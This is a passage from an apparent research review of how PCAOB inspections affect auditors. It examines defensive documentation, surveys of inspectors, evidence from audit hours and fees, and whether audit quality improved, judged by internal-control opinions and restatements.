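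Griffith and colleagues blame standards and firm policies that emphasise verifying management's model, along with the division of knowledge between auditors, who know the client, and specialists, who know valuation. Auditors had applied methods that work for routine accounts to uncertain ones. The researchers think the way regulators inspect reinforces this habit but is not its root cause. That seems plausible, since an inspector can follow a list of checked details in a file far more easily than a general sense that the forecast is too optimistic.

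The auditors were trying in good faith to be sceptical, so their case differs from defensive documentation, even though the files might look alike. Less inspection would not end the habit if it comes mainly from firms' methods and how they divide the work.

Regulators have mostly attributed the persistent findings about estimates to poor auditing. Glover, Taylor and Wu (2019), in *Mind the Gap*, gathered evidence from experienced auditors and concluded that the findings arise partly because auditors and inspectors interpret the standards and weigh the same evidence differently, and so disagree about how much evidence is enough. Because the study relied on auditors' accounts, it shows that they perceive this disagreement, but not who is right about any particular audit.

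*The Gap between Auditing Experts' Performance and Regulatory Expectations*, a January 2015 conference paper, reports that audit partners doubted whether the precision the PCAOB expected was attainable for the most uncertain estimates. In the goodwill example, at a 9 percent discount rate, the business is worth its $450 million only if growth exceeds about 2.3 percent a year. No one can forecast perpetual growth to a fraction of a percentage point, and a longer memo doesn't make the forecast more precise. An honest file would record that the value could fall on either side of $450 million.

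The partners wanted inspectors to concentrate more on the riskiest parts of each audit. They also wanted specific guidance on the evidence, procedures and documentation that an estimate requires. These requests are in tension. Guidance would settle some of the disagreements, but firms could also turn a detailed official list of required documents into another checklist.

### What inspectors have noticed

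The largest survey of inspectors is Hanlon and Shroff's *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* (2022). They surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries, about 27 percent of the inspection staff at their boards. They asked 37 questions, including how often auditors respond to inspectors' feedback in particular ways.

| How auditors respond | Inspectors who see it frequently or very frequently |
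|---|---|
| More documentation | 86% |
| Firm-wide training | 83% |
| More testing | 64% |
| Closer scrutiny of management's estimates | 64% |
| Changes to the firm's own quality reviews | 62% |
| Removing weaker partners from public-company audits | 39% |
| Changes to controls over independence | 38% |
| Changes to how engagement partners are paid | 30% |

More documentation was the change that the most inspectors reported seeing often, as the auditors' complaints would suggest. But nearly two-thirds of the inspectors also often saw more testing and closer scrutiny of estimates, so they don't believe that auditors are only writing more. The percentages are shares of inspectors, not audits, and they don't show how much writing or testing was added. An inspector could report both changes at a firm that added forty pages of documentation and only one test.

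Inspectors and auditors also give similar accounts of why auditors respond to inspection. Eighty percent of inspectors agreed that auditors want to keep criticism out of the inspection report, and 74 percent agreed that they want to reduce the risk of enforcement and fines. In the Netherlands, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose systems most resemble the PCAOB's, the figures were 90 and 81 percent. The inspectors' answers therefore support what auditors say about their own fear. Supporters of inspection would add that it is meant to make auditors afraid of being caught doing poor work.

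Fifty-seven percent of inspectors thought that auditors ignored feedback because they dismissed the problem as a one-off mistake. Many also believed that auditors ignored it because they cared more about keeping fees low than about improving audits.

The inspectors also answered questions about cheating. Only 8 percent said that auditors never "fix" closed files to prepare for an inspection, 48 percent said that this was rare, and 44 percent gave neither answer. A larger share, 33 percent, said that auditors never improperly obtain confidential information about coming inspections, and 48 percent called it rare. These answers are largely suspicions, because an inspector who could prove that a firm had tampered with a file would have an enforcement case. The temptation existed before the PCAOB did. In a survey by Russell and Armitage (2006), almost half the firms said that they had worked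 on the selected papers before giving them to a peer reviewer.

Hanlon and Shroff tried to check the inspectors' answers against companies' discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on accounting choices and that a statistical model cannot explain from the company's business. Large discretionary accruals, whether positive or negative, may mean that managers are adjusting profits and the auditor is letting them. Discretionary accruals shrank after inspections began, and shrank more where inspectors said auditors responded with extra documentation.

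This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that the extra documentation is empty, because accruals also shrank more where inspectors reported extra training, more testing, closer scrutiny of estimates and the removal of weak partners. The answers are averaged for each of about 20 boards, so the effect of writing more is hard to separate from the effect of everything else that conscientious firms did at the same time.

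Inspectors chose to work for a regulator and may describe it too favorably, as Hanlon and Shroff acknowledge. But their pay and promotion depend little on performance, and most said they took the job for better work-life balance and out of interest in auditing. This makes it less likely that they invent problems to get ahead, which some auditors suspect them of doing.

Hanlon and Shroff also argue that inspectors see many firms and audits, while most auditors judge the system by the one or two inspections they have been through. Inspectors are therefore better placed to say what firms have changed. But they are in a worse position to judge whether auditors now think less, because they arrive months later and never see a tired team choose between finishing a memo and making another phone call.

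Eldar Maksymov and Kimberly Westermann have since interviewed 25 former PCAOB inspectors whose experience spanned 2004 to 2021. Their research suggests several ways to improve the inspection process, according to Starling Insights' *Shortcomings in the US PCAOB's Inspection Process* (2023). Former inspectors can criticise the PCAOB without risking their jobs there, so their complaints deserve more weight than those of the auditors they inspected.

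### What happened to firms that argued

An auditor who thinks a finding is wrong could dispute it instead of adding paperwork. Ege, Knechel and colleagues (2020), in *A Multi-Method Analysis of the PCAOB's Relationship With the Audit Profession*, studied what happened when large firms publicly disputed findings in the PCAOB's early years. They measured the tone of the firms' published replies to inspection reports, then interviewed eight inspectors and six partners who had been involved.

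Firms that replied more negatively were more likely to have later findings that led a client to restate its accounts. The PCAOB was also more likely to publish its criticisms of their quality control, which normally stay private. The interviews suggested that the PCAOB treated public disagreement as a sign that a firm wasn't complying and took it into account in later inspections. The firms eventually stopped disagreeing in public, and the researchers think a culture of resentment may have formed.

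Ege, Knechel and colleagues (2020), in *Supplemental datasets for examination of the PCAOB's relationship with the audit profession*, published the interview passages that seemed to contradict their explanation. These answers are not typical. One partner complained that a team could do "exactly what the firm told you to do" and still receive a finding. Another said the inspectors' attitude was at times "that's the answer, not what you guys think".

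An inspector who had once worked at a large audit firm remembered colleagues there worrying about budgets and fees, and found it refreshing that at the PCAOB "we don't care how long something takes" as long as the answer is right. An auditor with a fixed fee would have good reason to worry about that attitude. Another inspector denied any retaliation, explaining that if a firm says it won't fix something because it sees no problem, a planning team will naturally look there again.

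The researchers also matched 15 dissenting letters from 2004 to 2012 with the inspection reports that followed. In June 2008, for example, the audit firm Crowe Horwath disagreed with findings in areas including banks' allowances for loan losses. The next inspection began that August and produced another finding on loan losses, and the same thing happened a year later. Inspectors had good reason to examine loan losses during the banking crisis, so the repeated findings are not clear evidence that they were punishing the firm for disagreeing.

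The link with restatements supports the inspectors' version to some extent. A restatement usually means that the company accepts there was an error in its accounts, while a harsh comment can come from an inspector's irritation, so at least some of the firms that argued had real problems in their audits. Publishing the quality-control criticisms is easier to see as a penalty, because the Board decides whether a firm has fixed them.

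Firms had little to gain from arguing with inspectors in public. A partner who expects to lose the argument and attract more attention by having it will find it easier to add whatever the inspector wants to the file. This is probably one way that disputed views about evidence lead to permanent documentation practices.

### The practices that people describe

Together, the studies identify fairly specific things that auditors do in response to inspection. All but a few of these practices can be done innocently.

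| Practice | Who describes it | When it might help the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory checklists | Partners interviewed by Dowling and colleagues | Teams really do forget the steps |
| More documentation than the work needs | Auditors in Westermann and colleagues; inspectors in Hanlon and Shroff report more documentation, but not that it is excessive | Next year's team or the reviewing partner uses it |
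| Ticking boxes in place of critical thinking | Auditors in Westermann and colleagues | It doesn't |
| Work meant to impress an inspector | Auditors in Westermann and colleagues | The file also becomes clearer to other readers |
| Less attention to technical accounting | Some auditors in Westermann and colleagues | It doesn't |
| Shifting effort to topics that the regulator has singled out | Moroney, as a danger | Those topics are the riskiest ones for the client |
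| Checking management's estimate piece by piece | Auditors in Griffith and colleagues | The figure is routine and involves little judgment |
| More training and changed internal reviews | Inspectors in Hanlon and Shroff | They cover reasoning as well as the form of the file |
| Reworking closed files before an inspection | Inspectors in Hanlon and Shroff, many of whom think it rare | It doesn't, because the opinion is already out |
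| Giving up public disagreement | Inspectors and partners in Ege and colleagues | The inspector was right |

### How far to believe the answers

Twenty interviews are enough to discover a practice but too few to measure how common it is. If one auditor in ten had seen a particular practice, the chance that at least one of 20 randomly chosen auditors had seen it would be

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

If 10 of 20 interviewed auditors had seen box-ticking, the true share in the profession could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent. The range is actually wider, because researchers interview people who agree to talk, and auditors with a grievance may be more willing to do so. The interviews are strong evidence that box-ticking happens, but they don't show whether it happens on most audits or only on a few that auditors remember with irritation.

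Auditors also have mixed interests. An auditor who wants lighter regulation has reason to call the paperwork pointless, and one who admits to thinking less critically can blame the regulator. But one inspector in Ege and colleagues' study suggested that accepting the PCAOB's demands helped firms raise their fees, in which case firms might not want much lighter regulation.

Answers are most believable when they go against the speaker's interest. Auditors who resented inspection still told Westermann and colleagues that it had improved audits. Inspectors, who would presumably prefer to be known for making auditors test more, named documentation as the most common response. Praise that auditors give directly to the regulator is weaker evidence, because few firms seem likely to tell it anything else. In December 2013, PCAOB chairman James Doty told a conference that firms said inspection had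 improved audit quality, as Gonzalez (2013) reported in *Per Jim Doty, The Firms Think PCAOB Inspections Improve Audit Quality*.

Auditors made similar complaints about peer review, when they inspected each other. In a 1993 survey that Löhlein cites, almost all the firms said that peer review improved their compliance with professional standards, but about half doubted that it made them better at detecting material errors. In a 1996 survey, more than a third of the firms in one peer-review programme and almost two-thirds in another called the process more "cosmetic" than "substantial". So the PCAOB cannot be the only cause of auditors' suspicion that reviews reward appearances. In the later interviews, auditors also express fear, which peer reviewers seldom inspired.

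That fear may be out of date. The main American interviews took place no later than 2017, and the former inspectors' experience ended in 2021. In September 2026, a commentary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog gave reasons to suspect that the PCAOB was under pressure to go easy on the largest audit firms. Partners at those firms might now describe a much less frightening regulator, even if their staff still fill in checklists prompted by earlier inspections.

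## What records of audit hours and fees show

Auditors log their hours client by client, so time records are a better source than interviews on how much longer audits take. The few researchers who have seen such records found that teams work longer after a bad inspection, and that their clients then restate their accounts less often. But auditors at some firms in the same records worked longer and did worse audits.

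### Why researchers often have to use fees

American public companies disclose what they pay their auditors but not how many hours the auditors worked. The PCAOB collects data on hours from the largest firms and keeps it confidential. Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?* describes a dataset from the PCAOB's annual data request that covers the four largest firms' audits of public companies from 2008 to 2016.

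Most of the researchers who use such data are PCAOB economists or visiting fellows. The Board approves their topics but doesn't evaluate their conclusions. The accounting professor Daniel Aobdia wrote or co-wrote six of the 12 published papers in the PCAOB's *Publications and Working Papers*. Because the records are confidential, outsiders can't repeat the analyses, so much of the evidence on hours depends on how one person handled the data.

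In November 2024, the PCAOB adopted a rule that would have made some of this public. *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024) would have required the auditors of larger companies to report eight measures, including staff workload, experience and the allocation of audit hours. "Allocation" meant the split between hours worked before and after the client's year-end, so readers still wouldn't have learned how many hours went into paperwork. The Board withdrew the rule on February 11, 2025, before the SEC had decided whether to approve it. The accounting industry had widely opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025). In June 2026, the Board asked the public whether to take the project up again, as Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* reported.

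Most researchers therefore study fees. Roughly,

fee = hours × rate per hour + charge for risk

A researcher who sees only the audit fee can't tell why it rose. Suppose an audit takes 10,000 hours at $200 an hour, with no charge for risk, and costs the client $2 million. The next year, the fee is $2.18 million. The team may have worked 900 more hours, or it may have worked the same hours while the firm added $180,000 to cover the chance of a lawsuit or a penalty. The firm may also have raised its rate to $218 because the client had no other firm to hire.

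Fees and hours can move in opposite directions. Using PCAOB data, Gipper, Hail and Leuz found in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* that fees rise and hours fall the longer a partner stays with a client. A researcher who used fees to measure effort would wrongly conclude that these partners' teams were working harder every year.

### Hours after a finding and after a clean inspection

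*The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (Aobdia 2018) provides the most direct evidence on how inspection changes audit hours. As a fellow at the PCAOB, Aobdia had its inspection records for 2003 to 2013, including the client names omitted from public reports. For the eight largest firms, Aobdia also had the hours spent on each audit from 2008 to 2013, broken down by staff seniority.

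In the year after a Part I finding (now a Part I.A finding), hours on the client's audit rose by 9 percent compared with audits that inspectors had not reviewed, and partners' hours rose by 20 percent. Two years after the inspection, the client's restatements were less frequent. These figures appear in Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018), an article from the business school where Aobdia then taught. Quality improved most when the firm had also received a Part II criticism of its quality control, perhaps because fixing a firm-wide problem helps every audit.

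Audit firms had argued that many findings were about documentation or were simply differences of judgment. Aobdia replied that the findings are "more than just documentation", since partners wouldn't add so much of their time just to fix documentation. But in a 10,000-hour audit where partners work 500 hours, a 9 percent rise adds 900 hours, and partners work only 100 of them. Less senior staff work the other 800, and the breakdown by seniority doesn't show what they do. The partners might also spend their 100 hours reading longer memos. Better documentation alone doesn't correct a client's accounts, so the fall in restatements is better evidence that some of the extra work was useful.

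That fall may have other explanations. An audit that fails inspection may have been done in an unusually bad year, perhaps because a manager left halfway through, and the next year's audit might have been better even without an inspection. Clients of the larger firms were also more likely to change auditors after a finding, sometimes because the firm dropped them for being difficult, so some of the improvement might be due to a new auditor.

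Neither explanation works as well for audits that inspectors never reviewed. Aobdia found that hours also rose on these audits if another audit in the same office, or under the same partner, had received a finding. The clients need not have changed, so their auditors were probably responding to the inspectors. But the extra hours could have gone into testing a doubtful forecast properly or into copying a colleague's new forms into every file.

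After a clean inspection, the quality of the client's financial reporting fell the next year, and audit hours fell two years later. Aobdia suggests that teams "might tend to relax a little" because a clean result makes another inspection of the same audit less likely the following year. They may also conclude that they have been doing more than the PCAOB requires. Aobdia argues that auditors tend to move towards the level of work that just avoids a finding, whether or not the inspection was clean.

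The hypothetical partner deciding how to spend an hour would do the same. If a clean result cut the chance of inspection from 30 to 10 percent, an hour of documentation would be worth 0.1 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.20 to the partner, and an hour of judgment would be worth 0.1 × 0.005 × 100 + 0.20 = 0.25. Both are less than the 0.30 an hour costs, so the partner would stop adding hours of either kind.

The decline in quality suggests that the effort auditors withdrew was not all paperwork, and that fear of inspectors had led them to do some real auditing. Oddly, quality fell a year before hours did. Teams may first have become less careful within the same hours, which would not show up in time records, or the audits that passed inspection may have had an unusually good year before the decline.

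The easing affects a large share of inspected audits, since 72 percent of them passed. But the PCAOB reviewed only about 50 of roughly 1,000 audits a year at each of the largest firms, so Aobdia believes the net effect of inspection is positive. Auditors who specialise in the client's industry didn't cut their hours or their quality after passing. Aobdia thinks this is because clients hire specialists for better work and would notice if it got worse.

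Alam, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report in *PCAOB inspection deficiencies and audit fees* that the extra hours after a finding did not bring in extra fees. In the $2 million audit example, a firm that works 10,900 hours for the same fee earns about $183 an hour instead of $200. A researcher who had only the fees would have concluded that the finding changed nothing. A firm that pays for the extra hours itself has a reason to look for the cheapest response that will satisfy inspectors.

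### When teams can predict the inspection

Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, used PCAOB data to study how teams at large audit firms behave when colleagues inspect their work. They mainly compared the audit that the firm reviews with the same client's audits before and after it.

An earlier version of the paper, *Do Audit Firms’ Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, reports that partners could predict when these inspections would come and even which of their audits the firm would choose. The teams, including the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit's quality, then put more effort into that audit, which made a good rating more likely.

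Teams that received a good rating immediately returned to their earlier level of effort, while teams that received a bad one worked harder on that client for several years. An auditor trying to find out whether the accounts were right would have no reason to work hardest in the one year when a colleague was going to review the audit, so this is strong evidence that teams work to satisfy the inspector.

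Aobdia and Petacchi found some evidence that the client's financial reporting improved in the year of an internal inspection, which they take as a sign that these inspections deter shirking. After a bad rating, the additional effort improved the client's reporting only if the PCAOB had not judged the firm's internal inspection programme deficient.

Aobdia (2016), in slides titled *Does the Organization and Culture of the Largest Audit Firms Influence...*, gives an example of a deficient internal review programme. In 2012 PCAOB inspectors examined three audits that the firm BDO had already reviewed internally. BDO's reviewers had rated two of them unsatisfactory, but the inspectors found six serious deficiencies that the reviewers had missed, at least one in each audit, although the reviewers had looked at the relevant areas.

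The earlier version of the internal inspection study concludes that additional effort under ineffective programmes "likely involves excessive documentation", a claim the published abstract omits. This is the closest the research on hours comes to finding defensive documentation, but it is an inference. The researchers saw hours rise without any improvement in the client's reporting. Excessive documentation could explain that, but the teams may also have tested the wrong accounts, repeated tests that were already adequate or spent days in meetings about the coming review.

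Competent and incompetent reviewers both led audit teams to work more hours, but financial reporting improved only under the competent ones. That is roughly what would happen if teams worked out what their reviewers could recognise and supplied it.

### Firms that worked longer and audited worse

More hours can also be a symptom of a badly run firm. Aobdia (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firm's Quality Control System Deficiencies*, compared large firms according to the PCAOB's unpublished criticisms of their quality control systems. Firms with more organisation-level problems put more hours into their audits but charged no more for them, and the audits were worse. Problems with the firm's culture, or "tone at the top", and with its audit methodology seemed to account for part of this.

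Other firms had more problems in how their teams carried out audits. These firms seemed to put in too little effort, so more hours might well have helped them. But an inspector would be wrong to simply demand more work from the badly organised firms too.

The 2016 slides give provisional sizes, based on 13,802 audits by the eight largest firms from 2008 to 2012. The slides report effects on the logarithm of hours, which convert to percentages as follows:

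| Type of hours | Firms criticised for tone at the top | Firms that fixed all the PCAOB's criticisms, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| All hours on the audit | 13% more | 7% fewer |
| Partners | 15% more | 13% fewer |
| Quality reviewers | 32% more | 14% more |

Firms that fixed more of the criticisms also had fewer restatements and fewer Part I findings the next year. Audits can therefore improve while partners work fewer hours. This weakens the argument that a rise in partners' hours must reflect more than documentation. The rise in reviewers' hours may mean that those firms benefited more from having a second person check the work.

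The comparison is mostly between firms, and there are only eight. A firm with a poor culture probably differs from the others in many ways, and Aobdia can control for only some of them. The hours could have gone into needless forms that a clumsy methodology required, or into redoing work that badly trained staff got wrong.

*The Economics of Audit Production* (Aobdia, Choudhary and Newberger, 2024) used more detailed records to compare audits by team role and phase, and found a similar result for partners. The lead partner's time was not associated with how effective the audit was, but more time from other experienced team members, such as managers and directors, was associated with more effective audits.

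Audits were also more effective when the team did more of the work before the final phase. This fits the idea that writing and thinking help most while the conclusion is still open. But the same pattern would also appear if teams that discovered problems in the last few weeks had to work extra hours at the end to deal with them.

### Fees at firms that the PCAOB inspects every year

Only audit firms with more than 100 public clients are inspected every year, so researchers can compare them with other firms without using confidential data. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* (Tanyi and Litt, 2017) makes this comparison among firms outside the four largest between 2000 and 2011.

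From 2000 to 2003, before regular inspections, the study found no significant difference between the two groups in fees or in any of three measures of quality. From 2004 to 2011, clients of the annually inspected firms paid significantly higher fees. They were also less likely to misstate their accounts or to just reach analysts' profit forecasts, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the figures to meet them. The third measure was how often auditors issued a going-concern opinion, which warns that a client might not survive. The groups differed on this only among clients in financial distress, for whom the annually inspected firms were more likely to issue one.

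The design is stronger than a simple comparison of big and small firms, because the gap opened when inspections began. Tanyi and Litt also matched similar clients across the two groups and got consistent results. When a firm moved from inspection every three years to annual inspection, its clients' fees rose and their reporting improved. But such firms had usually been growing, and growth can bring better staff and higher prices even without a change in inspection.

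The two groups also came to have different clients. After 2004, but not before, the annually inspected firms were more likely to drop risky clients and take on safe ones. Safer clients should have fewer misstatements whoever audits them. Some of the apparent gain in quality may therefore come from risky clients moving to firms inspected less often, which would do little for investors as a whole. The higher fees are harder to explain this way, since safe clients normally cost less to audit.

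Fees rose in both groups after 2004, but new rules on internal control came in at about the same time, and Tanyi and Litt acknowledge that it is hard to separate the effects. After an inspection report with deficiencies, the effects on clients' reporting quality were similar in the two groups, but fees rose significantly more at the annually inspected firms, so their clients apparently paid more for a similar improvement. The extra fees might have paid for paperwork, but they might equally have paid for nothing extra if these firms were better able to pass on their costs.

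In a preliminary study of smaller firms, *PCAOB Inspections and Audit Fees*, Offermanns (2011) tried to find out whether higher fees meant more work. He used 139 first-time inspections to compare fees before and after inspection for clients of firms with deficient reports and clients of firms with clean ones. Fees rose more at the deficient firms, especially where competition had been strong or the client had shown little interest in a good audit. Low fees may have tempted those auditors to do less work than they should have.

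The deficient firms also increased their professional staff. Offermanns takes this as evidence that the fees paid for effort, since a firm that was only charging for risk wouldn't need more staff. The check is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the additional staff tested forecasts or wrote memos. Offermanns notes that investors gain only if the extra work reduces the risk of a bad audit enough to justify the fee. An earlier analysis by Lennox, which used each firm's average fee instead of individual clients' fees, found no rise in fees.

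### Why fees fell after some findings

Inspectors may criticise an auditor for testing too little or for missing an error in the client's accounting. Alam and colleagues separated these two kinds of finding in inspection reports from 2004 to 2021 and examined audit fees for 98,393 client-years.

Audit fees were higher after PCAOB inspectors faulted a firm's procedures and lower after they found accounting errors that the firm had missed. The researchers suggest that a firm with weak procedures charges clients for the cost of fixing them, while a firm that missed an accounting error is more seriously embarrassed and accepts lower fees to keep its clients. Most of the pattern came from firms that the PCAOB inspects annually.

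Bargaining must explain part of the result for at least the accounting errors, because if fees measured only effort, auditors would be responding to their worst mistakes by working less, which seems very unlikely. The rise in fees after procedural findings may therefore not all reflect extra effort either. That rise is consistent with the complaint about defensive documentation, since procedural findings are the easiest for a firm to answer with another form, but it is equally consistent with auditors now doing tests they used to skip.

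Alam and colleagues' comparison is also less precise than Aobdia's. They didn't have the names of the inspected clients, so they had to relate a firm's findings to the fees of its clients in general. A change in the fee for the criticised audit could go undetected among hundreds of others, and anything else that happened to the firm that year could affect the result.

Earlier studies of fees have had mixed results. Alam and colleagues cite work by Acito and others, who found no change in fees at the largest firms after an inspection report. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found higher fees after reports with many internal control deficiencies. Vanstraelen and Zou found that small firms with criticisms of their quality control charged more only if they fixed the problems, which makes this result the easiest of the three to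 interpret as payment for work.

### No public data separates testing from writing

No public dataset divides audit hours into testing, thinking and writing. Researchers have used confidential records that divide hours by who worked them and sometimes by when, but none of their studies reports what the auditors were doing in those hours.

| Study | What it compares | Finest breakdown of the work |
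|---|---|---|
| Aobdia, on inspection findings | Inspected and uninspected audits, before and after | Hours by seniority |
| Aobdia and Petacchi | The same client's audits around an internal inspection | Effort of the team, including its lead partner and quality reviewer |
| Aobdia, on quality control | Large firms with more and fewer criticisms | Hours of partners and quality reviewers |
| Aobdia, Choudhary and Newberger | Audits with different teams and timing | Hours by role and phase |
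| Tanyi and Litt | Firms above and below 100 public clients, before and after inspections began | Fees only |
| Offermanns | Small firms with deficient and clean first reports | Fees and number of staff |
| Alam and colleagues | Clients of firms with different kinds of finding | Fees only |

Statistical methods can only partly make up for this. Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, propose a model of how auditors respond to inspection but have not yet estimated it on real data. They treat hours as an unreliable signal of true effort, which includes the rigor of the tests and the soundness of the judgments. They classify a firm as high-effort if it works more hours than its size, clients and industries would predict. They can't tell from the data how often this label is correct, so they start by assuming 70 percent and then try other values.

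The assumption makes a considerable difference. Suppose that 60 percent of firms get the high-effort label. The true share is then

(share with the label − error rate) / (1 − 2 × error rate)

If the labels are right 70 percent of the time, this gives (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.4, or 75 percent. If they are right 90 percent of the time, it gives (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.8, or about 63 percent.

Defensive documentation would cause a further problem because the model assumes that hours are an equally good signal of effort at every firm, an assumption Liu and Matsuno list as a simplification. If firms add paperwork after a finding, their hours become a worse measure of effort just when researchers most want to know how they responded.

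Even a time sheet with a line for "documentation" wouldn't reliably separate paperwork from audit work, because an auditor who notices a flaw in a forecast while writing the memo is doing both at once. The claim that the extra hours were mostly paperwork therefore needs other evidence, such as what auditors say, whether errors in the accounts became rarer, and how auditors behave in experiments.

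## Whether audit quality rose

If the extra hours made audits better, auditors should have caught more misstatements, and fewer companies should have had to correct their published accounts. Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they infer it from auditors' opinions, clients' restatements and profits, and inspectors' findings. A longer file could improve some of these measures even if auditors' judgment stayed the same.

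### Warnings about weak controls

The opinion on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is one of the better measures of audit quality. Auditors must issue an adverse opinion if they find a material weakness, which is a flaw serious enough to let a material error into the accounts. Better paperwork alone shouldn't change how often they issue one. As DeFond and Lennox point out in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, an auditor who tested the controls properly but didn't document the tests would reach the same opinion after learning to document them.

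The Big Four audit firms issued adverse opinions to 10 percent of the clients whose controls they audited in 2005, but only 1.9 percent in 2010. Companies had probably fixed some of their controls, but the share also fell among clients that later restated their accounts for the year, from 19.9 to 3.8 percent. A company that publishes materially wrong accounts almost certainly had a material weakness in its controls, so auditors were missing a larger share of these weaknesses.

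The SEC had suspected this, and in 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to focus on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). At the average Big Four firm, the share of inspected audits with an ICFR deficiency then rose from 3.8 percent in 2010 to 32.7 percent in 2013.

DeFond and Lennox used this crackdown to test whether criticism changes what auditors report. They collected 13,933 ICFR opinions that 102 audit firms issued for financial years 2010 to 2013. For each inspection report, they calculated the share of inspected audits with an ICFR deficiency, then looked at the opinions the firm issued before its next report came out. They compared each firm with itself at other times, so a firm that had always been strict couldn't produce the result. They also removed any change that affected all firms in the same year, such as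 a general worsening of controls, and adjusted for differences between clients, such as size, losses and the previous year's opinion.

Auditors issued more adverse opinions after harsher inspection reports. When the ICFR deficiency rate rose from 2.7 percent (the tenth percentile) to 38.5 percent (the ninetieth), the predicted chance of an adverse opinion rose from 2.0 to 5.2 percent, or about 32 more adverse opinions per 1,000 clients. Criticism of other parts of the audit had no detectable effect on these opinions, which suggests that auditors were fixing what inspectors had criticised rather than becoming more cautious in general.

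Clients that later restated their accounts became more likely to receive an adverse opinion, and the link between misstated accounts and adverse opinions did not weaken. If firms had been placating inspectors by giving adverse opinions to clients that didn't deserve them, the extra opinions should have gone disproportionately to clients whose accounts were sound. Among the smaller firms, which the PCAOB inspects every three years, the increase for misstating clients was too uncertain to count as a finding. At the larger firms, an adverse opinion may prompt a company to search for errors and so lead to the restatement that seems to justify it.

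Issuing more adverse opinions would not have improved a firm's inspection results. Firms that had issued more of them before an inspection did no better in it, and inspectors did not criticise any firm in their reports for failing to issue one. Inspectors found that auditors had tested controls inadequately in about 17 percent of inspected audits, and had inadequately evaluated the seriousness of a weakness they knew about in about 2 percent.

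Testing whether a control worked mostly takes effort, while deciding how serious a known weakness is takes judgment. Adverse opinions became more common after inspectors criticised either one, which is some evidence that inspection changed auditors' judgments as well as their workload. But the effect of criticising tests came mainly from tests of controls over particular accounts. DeFond and Lennox detected no change in later opinions when inspectors criticised tests of computer controls or too much reliance on other people's work.

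Audit fees also rose after reports with high ICFR deficiency rates, though the rise was statistically significant only at firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. DeFond and Lennox take the rise as a sign of real work, since a firm that only issued more adverse opinions would have no extra costs to pass on. But a firm that wrote longer memos would have extra costs too, so the fees add little to the evidence from the opinions. The smaller firms may have done more work even though their fees didn't clearly rise, since 12 of the 18 auditors whom Johnson and colleagues asked about the cost of fixing deficiencies said that it was hard to pass on to clients.

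This is probably the best evidence that inspection made American auditors better at finding problems and not just at recording their work, but the improvement was modest. In 2013 the Big Four issued adverse opinions on the controls of only 9 percent of the clients whose accounts later needed restating. That was more than double the 2010 figure but less than half the 2005 one.

DeFond and Lennox also can't say whether the improvement was worth its cost. Because the PCAOB inspects every firm that audits American public companies, DeFond and Lennox could compare only firms that received more criticism with firms that received less. Their results also don't show whether auditors got better at the rest of the audit, where researchers have no published opinions to count.

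### Restatements, profits and survival

Restatements cover all of the accounts, and a company that restates has admitted that something was wrong. But a company restates only if somebody finds the error, and a careless auditor who misses it this year may well miss it next year too. Fewer restatements could therefore mean that accounts have improved or that auditors have become worse at noticing errors.

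Companies announced 858 restatements in 2013 and 402 in 2022, according to *Do PCAOB Inspection Deficiencies Signal a Firm's Audit Quality?* (Teitelbaum, 2024), an article for company directors by a Center for Audit Quality staff member. But the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) describes deficiency rates as rising after the pandemic, and in 2022 inspectors faulted 26 percent of the Big Four audits they reviewed, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The fall in restatements suggests that audits were improving, while the inspection results suggest that they were getting worse. National totals can't settle which is right, because restatements also depend on the number of public companies and the complexity of the accounting rules.

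Studies that follow particular audits or groups of firms are more informative. Aobdia's work on individual inspections is the strongest of these for American auditors, and it shows fewer restatements two years after an inspection finding. Tanyi and Litt's comparison of firms above and below 100 clients also suggests that quality rose, although the larger firms, which were inspected every year, were also dropping risky clients. Neither study shows how auditors prevented the errors. They could have done so by performing procedures they had previously skipped, such as counting inventory, or by questioning forecasts they would previously have accepted.

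Measures based on reported profits should reflect auditors' judgment better, because managers usually manipulate profits through estimates that auditors have to challenge. Carcello, Hollingsworth and Mastrolia (2011) found that discretionary accruals, the hard-to-explain part of profit, shrank among Big Four clients after inspections. But the PCAOB was inspecting all of the Big Four, so there was no uninspected group for comparison, and accruals might have shrunk anyway because much else had changed in American accounting after Enron.

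The decision to issue a going-concern warning about a client's survival depends almost entirely on the auditor's judgment. Gramling, Krishnan and Zhang (2011) studied small audit firms whose inspectors had criticised their work on this question and found no significant change in how often they later issued such warnings. This is weak evidence that inspection doesn't improve judgment, because inspectors rarely raised the subject. In the inspection reports for 2005 to 2007, DeFond and Lennox found going-concern deficiencies in only five of 650 inspected audits. From 2010 to 2013, inspectors found some kind of deficiency in 764 of 2,226 audits, but going-concern deficiencies in only five.

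Inspectors may hesitate to second-guess an auditor's prediction about whether a client will fail when the file contains a reasonable discussion of it. This seems more likely than auditors being unusually good at such predictions. If inspectors do hesitate, inspection puts the least pressure on auditors in one of the areas where they most need judgment, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory about hard-to-measure tasks would suggest.

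Average audit quality can also rise without any individual auditor improving. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act improved audits by prompting small, low-quality firms to stop auditing public companies. Such exits help investors as much as better work by the same auditors would, but they are unrelated to whether the remaining auditors write defensively.

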